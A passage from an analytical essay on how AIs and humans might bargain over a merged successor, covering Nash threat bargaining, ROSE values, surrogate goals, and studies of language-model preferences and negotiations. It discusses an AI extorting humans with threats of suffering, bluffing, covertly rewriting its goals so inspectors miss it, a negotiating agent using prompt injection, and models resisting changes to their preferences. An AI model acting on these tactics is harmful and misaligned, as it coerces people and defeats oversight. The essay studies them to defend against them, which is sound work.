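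The parties could limit their losses by setting a minimum weight, but a minimum high enough to protect the loser would also remove the bet. If neither Alice's nor Bob's weight could fall below 40 percent, neither could rise above 60 percent, and the robot would always halve the cake. A lower minimum, such as 20 percent, would preserve the bet but wouldn't protect the loser.

### One set of beliefs and one set of values

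The robot cannot follow this plan with a single set of probabilities and a single utility function, though that would be simpler. Suppose it gives red a probability of p and multiplies Alice's utility by a and Bob's by b. To match the plan with equal starting weights, it must count Alice's utility nine times as heavily when the cake is red as when it is green, which requires p = 0.9. It must do the reverse for Bob, which requires p = 0.1. These requirements conflict unless a or b is zero, in which case the robot ignores one of them altogether.

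This is an instance of a more general problem. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered procedures that derive a group's beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from its members' values. They proved that if such a procedure respects unanimous beliefs and guarantees Pareto optimality, the group's beliefs must be those of one member. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached similar conclusions from the standard axioms for choice under uncertainty, although exceptions exist in larger groups.

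In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin shows that if two people differ in both beliefs and values, a group that respects their shared preferences must copy one of them in everything. Under the Strong Pareto condition, even that is impossible. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) studies people who hold a range of beliefs instead of exact probabilities, and finds that even slight differences between them can force a planner to follow just one person.

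These theorems do not apply to Critch and Russell's agent because it changes whose values it favors depending on what it observes. We can also describe this by rewriting differences in belief as differences in utility. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai describes a view on which probabilities express how much an agent cares about each possible world. Alice could then accept a 50 percent chance of red if her utilities were multiplied by 1.8 in red worlds and by 0.2 in green worlds. Bob could accept the same chance with the multipliers swapped.

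With these new utility functions, the bet is still worth 0.5 × 54 = 27 to Alice, and halving the cake is still worth 0.5 × 36 + 0.5 × 4 = 20. If the cake is red, a successor with fixed, equal weights now scores giving it all to Alice at 54 and halving it at 36 + 4 = 40, so the successor carries out the bet. A fixed weighted sum therefore still works, at least when neither party rules out something the other thinks possible. But rewriting the utilities doesn't help Bob, who still gets nothing if the cake is red.

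Mongin found that the paradox disappears if utilities can depend freely on the state of the world, but he considered this a weak solution because the group's choices then no longer reveal what it believes. That matters in his example of an insurer who consults a panel of experts, but it probably matters less to two AIs that only need their successor to act well.

He also objects to the Pareto condition itself. Mongin (2017) calls an agreement like Alice and Bob's "spurious unanimity", since they both want the bet only because their beliefs and their interests are opposed. Whatever the true chance of red is, their expected utilities from the bet add up to 30, compared with 40 from sharing, so at least one of them would do better to share. If the true chance is 50 percent, both would do better to share. A successor that knew this would still have to take the bet if it followed their beliefs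 instead of its own. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) makes the related criticism that following the principals' beliefs is suboptimal when the agent is better informed, and suggests trying to unify the beliefs.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) showed that a group can average both beliefs and utilities under a weaker Pareto condition, which requires it to respect unanimity only in choices where everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, argues that groups should multiply beliefs instead, because averaged beliefs don't update properly on new evidence. With equal weights, both methods give red a probability of 50 percent, and the robot halves the cake.

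A moral observer could reasonably prefer that outcome, but Alice and Bob would not, because each is confident of winning the bet. Averaged beliefs also kept Dai's safe shut, and an AI that can refuse to merge has little reason to accept a successor it expects to leave it worse off.

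## The paperclip maximizer with a button: threats and the disagreement point

An AI can get better terms in a merger by making the other side worse off if there is no deal, even if it becomes no more useful to its partner. An example comes from *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, a LessWrong post about cooperation between AIs, where commenters debated whether a benevolent superintelligence should merge with a paperclip maximizer or switch it off.

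One commenter thought that if a war would destroy X resources, it would be better to merge and spend X/2 on paperclips. Another objected that this rewards the paperclip maximizer for being hard to switch off, so it would build weapons and defenses, and the arms race could end in war. The first commenter replied that the maximizer wouldn't need to build anything, because both sides would allow for the predicted losses from an arms race or war when they bargained. For example, if the maximizer had a button that could destroy half of the other side's utility, the merged AI would prioritize paperclips more.

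### Choosing a threat

In Nash's original bargaining model, the disagreement point is fixed. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) lets the parties influence it. Each party first commits to a threat, which is what it will do if the talks fail. Both parties learn the threats, and each then demands an amount of utility. If some feasible outcome satisfies both demands, they get what they asked for. Otherwise they carry out their threats.

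Nash argued that the parties will end up at his earlier solution, with the outcome of carrying out both threats as the disagreement point. Each party therefore chooses its threat for its effect on the deal. A party may even threaten something it would hate to do. The other side would have little reason to believe such a threat if the party could back out, so Nash assumed that both must follow through.

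Suppose humans and a paperclip AI are dividing a universe worth 1 in total, and the frontier is flat, so each unit of utility that one side gives up is a unit for the other. Without a deal, humans expect d1 and the paperclip AI expects d2. Agreement saves 1 − d1 − d2, and the Nash solution splits this equally. Humans therefore get

d1 + (1 − d1 − d2)/2 = (1 + d1 − d2)/2,

and the paperclip AI gets the rest.

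| The paperclip AI's threat | Disagreement point (humans, AI) | Deal (humans, AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting, with no button | (0.5, 0.3) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| A free button that halves what humans expect | (0.25, 0.3) | (0.475, 0.525) |
| The same button, but pressing it costs the AI 0.1 | (0.25, 0.2) | (0.525, 0.475) |

The paperclip AI gains 0.125 in utility from having a button it could press without harming itself, even though nobody presses it. It still gains 0.075 from having one that would also lower its own utility. In general, a threat gains its owner half the difference between the harm it would do to the target and the harm it would do to the owner, so it helps the owner whenever it would hurt the target more. Comparing these harms doesn't require judging whose suffering is worse, because the frontier fixes the rate at which the parties can trade utility.

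Humans could make threats too. If they had a button that halved the paperclip AI's 0.3 without lowering their own utility, and both sides threatened to press their buttons, the disagreement point would be (0.25, 0.15) and humans would get 0.55. Each side wants to maximize its own disagreement utility minus the other's, so their interests are completely opposed when they choose threats, even though both want a deal.

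So the commenter was right that the button would get the paperclip AI a larger share. On a flat frontier, though, the button changes the agreed division and not the weights.

Threats are much less effective when the parties want different resources. In the earlier example with two types of matter, a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI agreed on 150 paperclips and 150 thumbtacks. Even if the thumbtack AI could threaten, without losing anything itself, to leave its rival with no paperclips, the Nash solution would still be (150, 150). To get more, it would have to threaten an outcome that its rival considered more than 108 paperclips worse than having none, but an AI that only counts paperclips considers nothing worse than having none.

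### Why human values may be easier to threaten

Humans do consider some outcomes worse than nothing. Most people would prefer an empty galaxy to one full of suffering, so an opponent can make much worse threats against them.

Suppose humans assign 0 to a universe with nothing they value and 1 to a universe devoted entirely to what they value. If the paperclip AI can threaten, without giving up any paperclips, to create enough suffering to put humans at −0.7, the formula gives them (1 − 0.7 − 0.3)/2 = 0. They hand over the whole universe to prevent the suffering. Humans can't make an equally severe threat, because the worst they can do to the paperclip AI is leave it with no paperclips. If they could threaten that while still expecting 0.5 themselves, they would get 0.75.

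Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Moorhouse and MacAskill, gives the example of Bob, who cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she may then use for something he considers worthless. The essay adds that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat.

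This vulnerability comes from having strong dislikes. An AI that hated staples would have it, and an AI with values like ours probably would too. A merged successor would inherit it. If an outsider threatened to create suffering, a successor that maximized a weighted sum might give up paperclips to prevent it. A paperclip AI might therefore hesitate to merge with humans, or ask for a larger share as compensation.

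### Preparing for the negotiations

The claim that nobody has to build weapons depends on the parties bargaining based on what each *could* build. This would avoid an arms race, but humans would have to make concessions because of a button that doesn't exist. If only existing weapons count, the paperclip AI should be willing to give up almost 0.125 to get the free button before the talks begin.

The paperclip AI could also bluff. One commenter pointed out that a weak party can fake the size of its army, citing wooden missiles at a North Korean parade. If the AI would really lose 0.1 by pressing the button but pretended it would lose nothing, its share would rise from 0.475 to 0.525. Humans have an incentive to hide how much they care. If the AI could press the button at no loss to itself, and humans convinced it that they would lose only 0.1 instead of 0.25, their share would rise from 0.475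 to 0.55.

An AI could go further and rewrite its own goals before the merger. If it gave itself a slight desire to press the button, its threat would be more credible and its disagreement utility would rise. Since it doesn't expect to press the button, the new desire may hardly distort what it gets from the deal. Another party checking the AI's code would find a real desire to press the button and might not learn that the desire was new.

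The commenters also discussed an AI with a secret military advantage. The AI wants a larger share because of this advantage, but proving the advantage exists might ruin it. One suggestion was that the other AI could promise in advance to give it a larger share if an agreed check confirmed the advantage. The objection was that even mentioning a secret weapon helps the other side prepare for it, and that the secret might be a way of cheating on such promises.

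### What it would cost to carry out threats

In Nash's model, rational parties never carry out their threats. The threats change who gets what, but the parties still reach the Pareto frontier. The model would be too optimistic if some talks failed and the parties then carried out their threats.

Forethought thinks that even a small risk of threats being carried out could destroy much of the future's expected value. One reason is that many moral views give bad things more weight than good things, and another is that some bad things may take far fewer resources to make than anything good enough to compensate for them. Suppose 99 percent of all resources go to good uses and 1 percent go to carrying out threats, and that each unit used for threats does 100 times as much harm as a unit put to good use does good. The total is then 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than an empty universe.

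The damage depends a lot on which moral view is correct. If there is a limit to how good the future can be, and goods can offset modest harms, the future could still be mostly great even if a few threats are carried out. If goods and bads count separately, so that more good can't make up for the bad once the limit is reached, the future probably won't be mostly great. It could be worse than extinction if there is no limit on how much bads count. The essay recommends trying hard to prevent these threats, even if that requires sacrifices, but says that some parties would probably reject a legal system that reliably prevented them.

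The paper acknowledges that its research into threats was limited, and notes that little has been written publicly about them, partly because learning about the topic can itself make threats more likely. The argument seems sound within its scope, but it barely addresses how often talks between capable AIs would fail.

### Refusing to give in

The simplest defense is a policy of ignoring threats. If the paperclip AI knows that humans will insist on 0.6 whether or not it has a button, it has no reason to get one. If pressing the button would leave the AI worse off, it has no reason to do that either.

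But the paperclip AI may have its own policy of demanding 0.525 and pressing the button if it gets less. The two demands add up to 1.125, but the universe is worth only 1. If neither side backs down, humans end up with 0.25 and the paperclip AI with 0.3. A similar problem arises in the game of chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other. If each driver regards the other's refusal to swerve as a threat and refuses to give in, they crash.

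A policy of ignoring threats also needs a definition of a threat. The 0.3 that the paperclip AI expects from fighting would come at humans' expense, so the definition has to explain why humans should take the war into account but not the button. One answer is that the AI would fight for the resources even if humans couldn't be influenced, whereas it would press the button only to influence them. This distinction seems reasonable, but an AI that had learned to enjoy pressing the button would press it even if humans couldn't be influenced, so the button would no longer count as a threat and humans would have to take it into account.

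Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, suggested a less rigid policy of accepting unfair demands just rarely enough that making them brings no gain. Suppose humans consider 0.4 a fair share for the paperclip AI. If it demands 0.525 and would get 0.3 if they refuse, they can accept with a probability slightly below 4/9. The paperclip AI then expects slightly less than 4/9 × 0.525 + 5/9 × 0.3 = 0.4, so it would do better to ask for 0.4.

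This policy leaves some room for honest disagreement about what is fair, since a party that asks for slightly too much will usually still get a deal. But if the paperclip AI makes the demand anyway, humans expect only about 0.35, compared with 0.475 from giving in, and the AI presses the button more than half the time. So the policy works well against an AI that understands it and badly against one that is already committed to its demand.

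### The ROSE value

Another approach is to change the bargaining rule so that no one gains by making threats. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* traces the trouble with the usual rules to a contest in which each side tries to maximize its own utility minus the other's, as in Nash's model. In 2022, the LessWrong writer Diffractor proposed the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value as an alternative.

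In the simplest case, Bob chooses an action and Alice can only pay him. Suppose he has three options:

- The selfish option gives Bob 6 and Alice 0.
- The cooperative option gives Bob 4 and Alice 6.
- The spiteful option gives Bob 5 and Alice −10.

The cooperative option creates the most value, 10 in total, so under either rule Bob chooses it and Alice pays him. In Nash's model, Bob threatens the spiteful option because it gives him the largest lead over Alice. He ends up with (10 + 5 + 10)/2 = 12.5, and Alice with −2.5. Under the ROSE value, Alice pays Bob only enough to give him the 6 he would get if he ignored her and did what was best for himself. She pays him 2 and keeps 4. The spiteful option doesn't affect this payment because Bob wouldn't choose it for its own sake.

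When both can act, the rule starts from a hypothetical case in which one of them moves first and the other responds selfishly. The first mover can offer the other just enough to get it to cooperate. The second mover then offers the first as much as the first would have earned that way, and keeps the rest of what the two can gain by cooperating fully. The ROSE value is the average of the results over both move orders.

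Diffractor proved that the ROSE value doesn't change if everyone gets free buttons that destroy a fixed amount of someone else's utility, whatever the target does. Such a button makes all the target's options worse by the same amount, so it doesn't change how much anyone must concede to get cooperation. But a *conditional* threat, such as "I'll press this unless you give me what I want", worsens some of the target's options more than others and can still benefit whoever makes it.

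The button in the LessWrong exchange is a conditional threat if the paperclip AI presses it only when there is no deal. On the flat frontier, under Diffractor's version of the rule for bargaining problems, each party gets the most it could demand before the other would walk away, minus an amount that is the same for both. With the free button, humans could demand 0.7 and the paperclip AI could demand 0.75. Each gets 0.225 less than that, so humans get 0.475, the same as in the Nash solution.

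The rule does much better when the AI threatens humans with an outcome worse than getting nothing. If the paperclip AI can put humans at −0.7, it can demand the whole universe but no more. Humans can still demand 0.7. Each side gets 0.35 less than it demands, so humans get 0.35, whereas the Nash solution gives them nothing. Humans would also get 0.35 if the AI only threatened to put them at 0, so the AI gains nothing by also threatening suffering. For parties with human values, this may be the rule's most valuable feature.

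The ROSE value has some odd consequences. If a baker has already baked a loaf that he can only sell to Alice or throw away, he gets about a cent for it, because throwing it away would earn him nothing. To get more, he would have to agree on a price before baking. Some bargaining problems also have several ROSE solutions, so the parties would have to bargain over which one to use.

It's also unclear why the paperclip AI would agree to use the ROSE value. Diffractor did not derive it from assumptions about what self-interested agents would do, and an AI that can get everything under Nash's rule has an obvious reason to prefer that rule. The ROSE value might work as a norm among many AIs that all worry about being threatened, but in a single negotiation the party with the strongest threat can hold out for a different rule.

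### Surrogate goals

Surrogate goals address the damage from threats rather than the incentive to make them. According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives an example in which Bob lets an AI agent run his business. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless Bob leaves the local market. If the agent refuses, Alice may waste $100 and damage Bob's reputation. But Bob can make his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her running the advertisements. She can then threaten to burn the money instead, and she is as likely to get her way as before. If the agent refuses and she carries out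 this threat, Bob loses nothing.

In the button example, humans could give their negotiating AI a surrogate goal of preventing something harmless that would reduce the paperclip AI's utility as much as pressing the button would. The deal would still be (0.475, 0.525), so humans would concede as much to the threat as before. But if the talks failed, they would be left with 0.5 instead of 0.25. With a 10 percent chance of failure, this raises their expected utility from 0.4525 to 0.4775. A merged successor could also keep a surrogate goal for some protection against threats from outsiders.

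Alice has to believe that the agent really cares about burned money. Bob will be tempted to make it care a little less, and if she suspects this, she will go back to threatening his reputation. Even if the agent cares equally about both, she has no reason to switch from threatening his reputation. Bob could make the agent give in to those threats less often, but this could backfire if Alice hasn't noticed the surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AIs, suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate than about the original target, to compensate the threatener for switching.

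Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow such a policy. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and checked whether a model responded to both in the same way. They tried explaining the idea in a prompt and fine-tuning (further training) on examples. They also tried a three-step method, in which the model decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat, translates it into an ordinary one, and responds to the translation. Each step takes place in a separate conversation, so the model can't dismiss the threat on the grounds that nobody would really get hurt. In a variant, they fine-tuned a model to do the translation.

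Fine-tuning and a version of the three-step method worked about equally well, and both were far better than a simple prompt. The three-step method had the fewest side effects, such as trying to stop people from burning money when nobody had made a threat. This is encouraging, but the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, and the models only had to choose between giving in and refusing. The experiment also didn't settle how a suspicious opponent would verify the policy.

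### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) studies players who send representatives to play a game for them, and examines when restricting the representatives' options and changing what they value is sure to help every player. The players don't need to agree on what is fair or predict how the representatives will play. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) extends this kind of reasoning to someone who chooses which game a group will play.

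*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that rely on promises others can later check were kept, including promises to disarm. Dismantling the button in the example would not qualify, because the paperclip AI's share would fall from 0.525 to 0.4. Disarmament is more likely to qualify when both sides have weapons whose threats roughly cancel out.

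In another kind, the parties make the same demands as before but agree to honor the result of a simulated war if the talks fail. The Center on Long-Term Risk also describes a more modest version, in which two AIs are negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a 50 percent share, and the other demands 80 percent and threatens to trigger a doomsday device. They could keep these demands but agree that if the talks fail, they will fight without doomsday devices, so that both avoid the worst outcome.

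Making failure safer may encourage higher demands. An AI that would ask for 50 percent if failure meant a real war might ask for 60 percent if it only meant a simulated one. Its rival would then have a reason to reject the arrangement. The natural solution is for each AI to commit to the demands it would have made without the arrangement, but the other has to verify what it would have done in a situation that never arose. The parties might also come into conflict over which safe Pareto improvement to adopt.

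### When commitments collide

Even with these tools, two AIs could still end up in a conflict that neither wants. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource. Verifying what the other has done takes time, so both may lock in the demand before either discovers that the other has too.

They could try to avoid this by demanding 60 percent unless the other AI has already made an incompatible commitment. But an AI that makes this exception gives its rival a reason to make a high demand and wait for it to back down. Both may therefore decide that an unconditional commitment is safer.

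In *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, Wolitzky (2022) found that conflict can occur even when the parties know each other's preferences perfectly. In his model, one player claims some resources and the other sees the claim only imperfectly before accepting or contesting it. The less clearly the second player can see the claim, the greater the risk of conflict. When both players make claims, each is better off if its own claims are easier for the other to see precisely. An AI might therefore benefit from making its commitments easy to inspect, although this conflicts with its reasons for hiding its weapons and values.

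In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter thought that sufficiently rational agents would never go to war, and another replied with a similar objection. The political scientist James Fearon had argued that rational states fight mainly because they have private information or can't commit to a bargain. Superintelligences might be able to commit, but they would still have reasons to exaggerate their strength. The first commenter suggested that they could fight over 1 percent of the universe, or simulate the war, and treat the result as binding. The second doubted that this would help, since superintelligences that knew too little to reach a bargain might also know too little to agree to share information first.

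Fearon's argument also treats each state as a single decision maker. In practice, leaders may start a war because they get most of the benefits while others suffer most of the harm. The same commenter saw no reason why a superintelligence couldn't be divided this way. A human group certainly could be, if it relies on AIs and officials with different interests to negotiate for it.

In the 2024 work that the Center on Long-Term Risk builds on, DiGiovanni and colleagues describe conditions under which agents with clashing demands would each choose a safe Pareto improvement that leaves them no worse off than if they had given in completely. Two AIs that each demanded 60 percent would then get at least 40 percent each. The result assumes that they commit simultaneously, can verify each other's hypothetical behavior, and don't expect to be punished for taking part. Nobody knows yet how far these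 assumptions can be relaxed.

Early AIs may not be good at this kind of reasoning. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that general intelligence doesn't guarantee skill at bargaining. The center expects advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements anyway, but it worries that earlier decisions could rule them out. For example, developers might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed all the humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans. It thinks this would add little risk of misalignment, although a badly designed AI might then have a reason to make humans unreachable.

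## Language models as test cases: measured preferences and bargaining

The bargains described so far assume that each AI's preferences fit a utility function and that the AIs seldom miss a deal that would benefit both sides. Researchers have begun to test both assumptions on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

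In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two briefly described outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The 500 outcomes included getting a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders, since a model may favor whichever option comes first.

They then fitted a utility function to the answers. Their method assumes that the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average, so that a model will sometimes pick the option it usually likes less. The probability that it picks x over y is

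P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal (bell-shaped) curve. If x's average is 1 higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x about 84 percent of the time. The test is whether numbers fitted to some of a model's choices can predict the rest.

The fitted utility functions predicted models' choices better as the models got larger. Preference cycles, where a model picks x over y, y over z, and z over x, also became rarer. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in one out of four triples, while the largest models did so in less than 1 percent.

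A bargain also requires utilities that work for gambles. The fitted utilities may not, because they come from how consistently a model picks one outcome over another. So Mazeika and colleagues compared the utility of a lottery with the average utility of its prizes. The two were closer in larger models, even when the model had to work out the odds for itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average for the individual candidates.

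The researchers could also predict the fitted utilities from a network's internal activity, and their predictions were more accurate for larger models. This gives some support to Dai's suggestion that AIs could find the parts of their networks that encode their values, though predicting values from a network's activity is easier than isolating those parts.

Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, and its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. For quantities such as lives, a logarithmic curve often fitted the utilities well. Logarithmic utilities would make Alexander's 60–40 mix work, but a curve fitted to questionnaire answers is weak evidence about how an AI would value a second galaxy.

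Larger models were more averse to gaining power by coercion, which would be reassuring if the aversion extended to making threats. They were also more averse to futures in which their preferences had reversed. This could be an obstacle to a merger, since the successor's goals differ from those of each party. But a merger would give the models something in return for the change, which the questions did not offer.

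### How stable the preferences are

Fitting a utility function to one set of answers may prove less than it seems to. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model must answer with a single token (a word or part of one), the rule that selects the token is exactly a standard economic model of choice with random utilities. A model's answers to any one question can therefore always be described by utilities. The important test is whether those utilities stay the same when irrelevant features of the question change. The paper found that models were better at responding coherently to the economic content of a choice than at ignoring irrelevant features.

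Another check is to improve one option and see whether a model's support for it ever falls. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. For example, the worst version might be a drug that slightly eases a disease and the best a drug that cures it. A model that prefers the first drug to some other outcome should also prefer the cure. They compared 100 of these sets with 30 fixed alternatives, asking about each pair 20 times, and counted the cases in which a model's support never fell as the outcome improved.

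| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict in that a model fails a comparison if its support drops by a single answer out of 20 at any step, but lenient in that a model passes if it rejects all seven versions every time. The percentages therefore don't measure what share of a model's preferences are coherent. Still, the medium-sized model scored higher than the largest, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that coherence simply grows with size. All three models scored higher when they could reason before answering. That condition seems more relevant to a merger, since an AI would presumably reason before agreeing to one.

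Preferences can also depend on what a model is doing when it chooses. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, either with no context or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ranking of 50 outcomes stayed similar across these contexts, but rankings within a single subject varied a lot. The rates at which a model would trade one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47.

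A shift of that size could switch all of a successor's production from one good to the other in the earlier world of uniform matter, but it might change nothing in the example with two types of matter.

When the models compared countries in a separate test, the smallest model was the least sensitive to context and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive. Claude's values may be no less stable than the other models', since a model writing a video script for someone else may pick whatever suits the script. The parties to a merger would then need to know which of its answers express its own goal. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan (2025) had raised a similar problem with surveys of models' cultural values, showing that narrow experiments and a selective reading of the evidence can give an incomplete picture.

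A model may have several rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that, on questions about subjects ranging from radioactive half-lives to jokes, several hidden rankings predict a model's choices better than one does. If so, some of the variation that Mazeika and colleagues treated as random might come from the model switching between rankings. Such a model would resemble Ngo's coalition of smaller agents, and it might need to reach an internal bargain before it could bargain with other AIs or humans.

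Newer models seem steadier in choices about risk. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) suggests that this may be because they increasingly calculate expected value, which gives the same answer however the question is worded. If so, the steadiness comes from arithmetic rather than from a settled attitude to risk. That might be good enough for a bargainer, but the calculation requires utilities, which a real negotiation doesn't provide.

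### Whether models act on their preferences

A party to a merger should want its utility function maximized, but a model's ranking of options doesn't show that it wants anything. Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence that the two are linked. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time when asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, though naming a favorite is still close to answering a questionnaire.

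Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, offered models their preferred outcomes as rewards. They first measured the preferences of seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted about 94 percent of held-out choices. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. They told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won, sometimes one it ranked high and sometimes one it ranked low. Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

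The entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since entries written after a direct appeal to try hard won about 77 percent of the time against entries written without one. The models did respond to some consequences. When winning would fund something harmful, their entries won only about 40 percent of the time against entries with no such consequence, possibly because developers train models to avoid helping with harm.

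So a model's choices can fit a utility function very well without that function guiding its work. A more capable AI might be different, because agents that pursue long projects need something to keep them working toward their goals. Ajayi and colleagues also suggest using their test as a training signal to make agents more coherent. How closely future AIs resemble utility maximizers may therefore depend on what developers train them to be, and experiments on today's models can't settle that.

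### Negotiations between models

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test of bargaining, a competition in which 278 entrants wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and met in a round-robin tournament of 180,098 negotiations. Two of the four exercises were about the price of a used table or chair. The other two, an employment contract and a rental contract, covered several issues, so agents could gain by giving way on issues that mattered less to them in return for ones that mattered more.

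The agents reached a deal in 75 percent of the table negotiations, 68 percent of the chair negotiations, 69 percent of the employment negotiations and 63 percent of the rental negotiations. In the employment and rental exercises, each agent got 500 points if talks failed, so the disagreement point was (500, 500). Counting failures, pairs averaged a combined 3,267 points for employment and 3,807 for rental, which implies that the pairs that agreed averaged about 4,300 and 5,500. Compared with always agreeing on their usual terms, failed talks therefore reduced the agents' combined points by roughly a quarter in the employment exercise and about 30 percent in the rental exercise.

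Agents instructed to be friendly and sympathetic earned fewer points per deal than agents instructed to be forceful, but they did better overall because they reached more deals. The agent that earned the most points in the contract exercises was instructed to prepare at length, reasoning step by step about both sides' priorities, and to hide this reasoning from its opponent. It was also among the best at increasing the two sides' combined points, so pursuing its own interests didn't prevent it from finding efficient deals.

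Another agent used prompt injection, slipping instructions to the other model into an ordinary message, to get opponents to reveal what they would accept. It then pressed them for better terms. Nash's model does not include this kind of tampering. More capable AIs may resist such simple tricks, but their opponents may also use better ones.

More recent models fail less often, at least in simple trades. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) tested leading models in sales where a deal could benefit both sides but neither knew the other's limit. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a deal 96.7 percent of the time as a buyer and 91.7 percent as a seller, the lowest rate for any seller tested. Gemini conceded slowly, which probably explains both its failures and its large share of the gains when it did sell. OpenAI's o3 opened by asking for about three times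 its cost and still closed most of its deals.

Deal rates don't account for the value lost to delay. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining between firms in a supply chain, also measured the share of possible gains that models achieved, with and without a penalty for delay. Stronger and weaker models differed clearly in how often they reached a deal and in their gains before the penalty, but the evidence of a difference in gains was much weaker once the penalty was included.

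It's less clear that models respond to bargaining power as the theory predicts. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four models with human negotiators, including in six situations where one side had more power. The humans adapted to their position, but the models made extreme demands whatever their leverage, and more capable models didn't negotiate better. If AIs bargained like that, the disagreement point would have much less influence on the weights than Nash's solution predicts. This seems unlikely to last, since a developer whose agent ignores its leverage loses money and has a reason to fix it.

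Agents that bargain for different people may also not stay loyal to them. Stanford HAI's *the art of the automated negotiation* describes buyers who paid about 2 percent more when their agents were weaker than the sellers'. In one case, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone, and the agent committed to pay $900. A human group that sends an AI to negotiate how much weight its values get in a successor AI could lose far more through a similar mistake, and might be unable to undo the deal.

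These results are some evidence of how models haggle, but they reveal little about the abilities Dai expects to make advanced AIs good at coordinating. The agents in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition could only exchange messages. They couldn't inspect each other's code, prove they would keep a promise, or build a joint successor. They also had no reputation to protect, because each negotiation was a single encounter.

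### Competition between misaligned advisers

Humans might do well among several misaligned AIs even without taking part in the bargaining. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, give conditions under which a person who consults such AIs does almost as well as with one aligned AI. In their example, a doctor asks AIs about treatments, and each AI's preferences favor both the patient's recovery and drugs made by its sponsor.

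Suppose two drugs are worth 0.5 and 0.7 to the doctor, who doesn't know which is better. Each AI adds 0.2 to the value of its sponsor's drug and subtracts 0.2 from the rival's. The first AI then values the drugs at 0.7 and 0.5, and the second values them at 0.3 and 0.9. Their utilities average 0.5 and 0.7, the same as the doctor's, because the biases cancel. The first AI would like to mislead the doctor, but the second AI gains 0.6 if she learns the truth.

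The general condition is that some weighted average of the AIs' utility functions, plus a constant, stays within ε of the user's utility for every action and every state of the world. The weights can't be negative, and nobody has to know what they are. Collina and colleagues proved that in any Nash equilibrium, where no AI can gain by changing only its own behavior, the user gets at least the utility a perfectly aligned AI would give her, minus 2ε. If utilities range from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, she loses at most 0.1.

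The proof is by contradiction. If she were getting less than that, any of the AIs could make her better off by switching to behave as an aligned AI would. Because her utility is close to a weighted average of theirs, that average would rise too, so at least one AI would gain by switching, and the original situation wasn't an equilibrium. The error ε enters once for the outcome before the switch and once for the outcome after it.

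This argument works only if the switch has the same result whichever AI makes it. That is true if an aligned AI could teach the user which action is best for her. Even if no AI could teach her this, it is true if she tries all the AIs and then uses only the one that serves her best.

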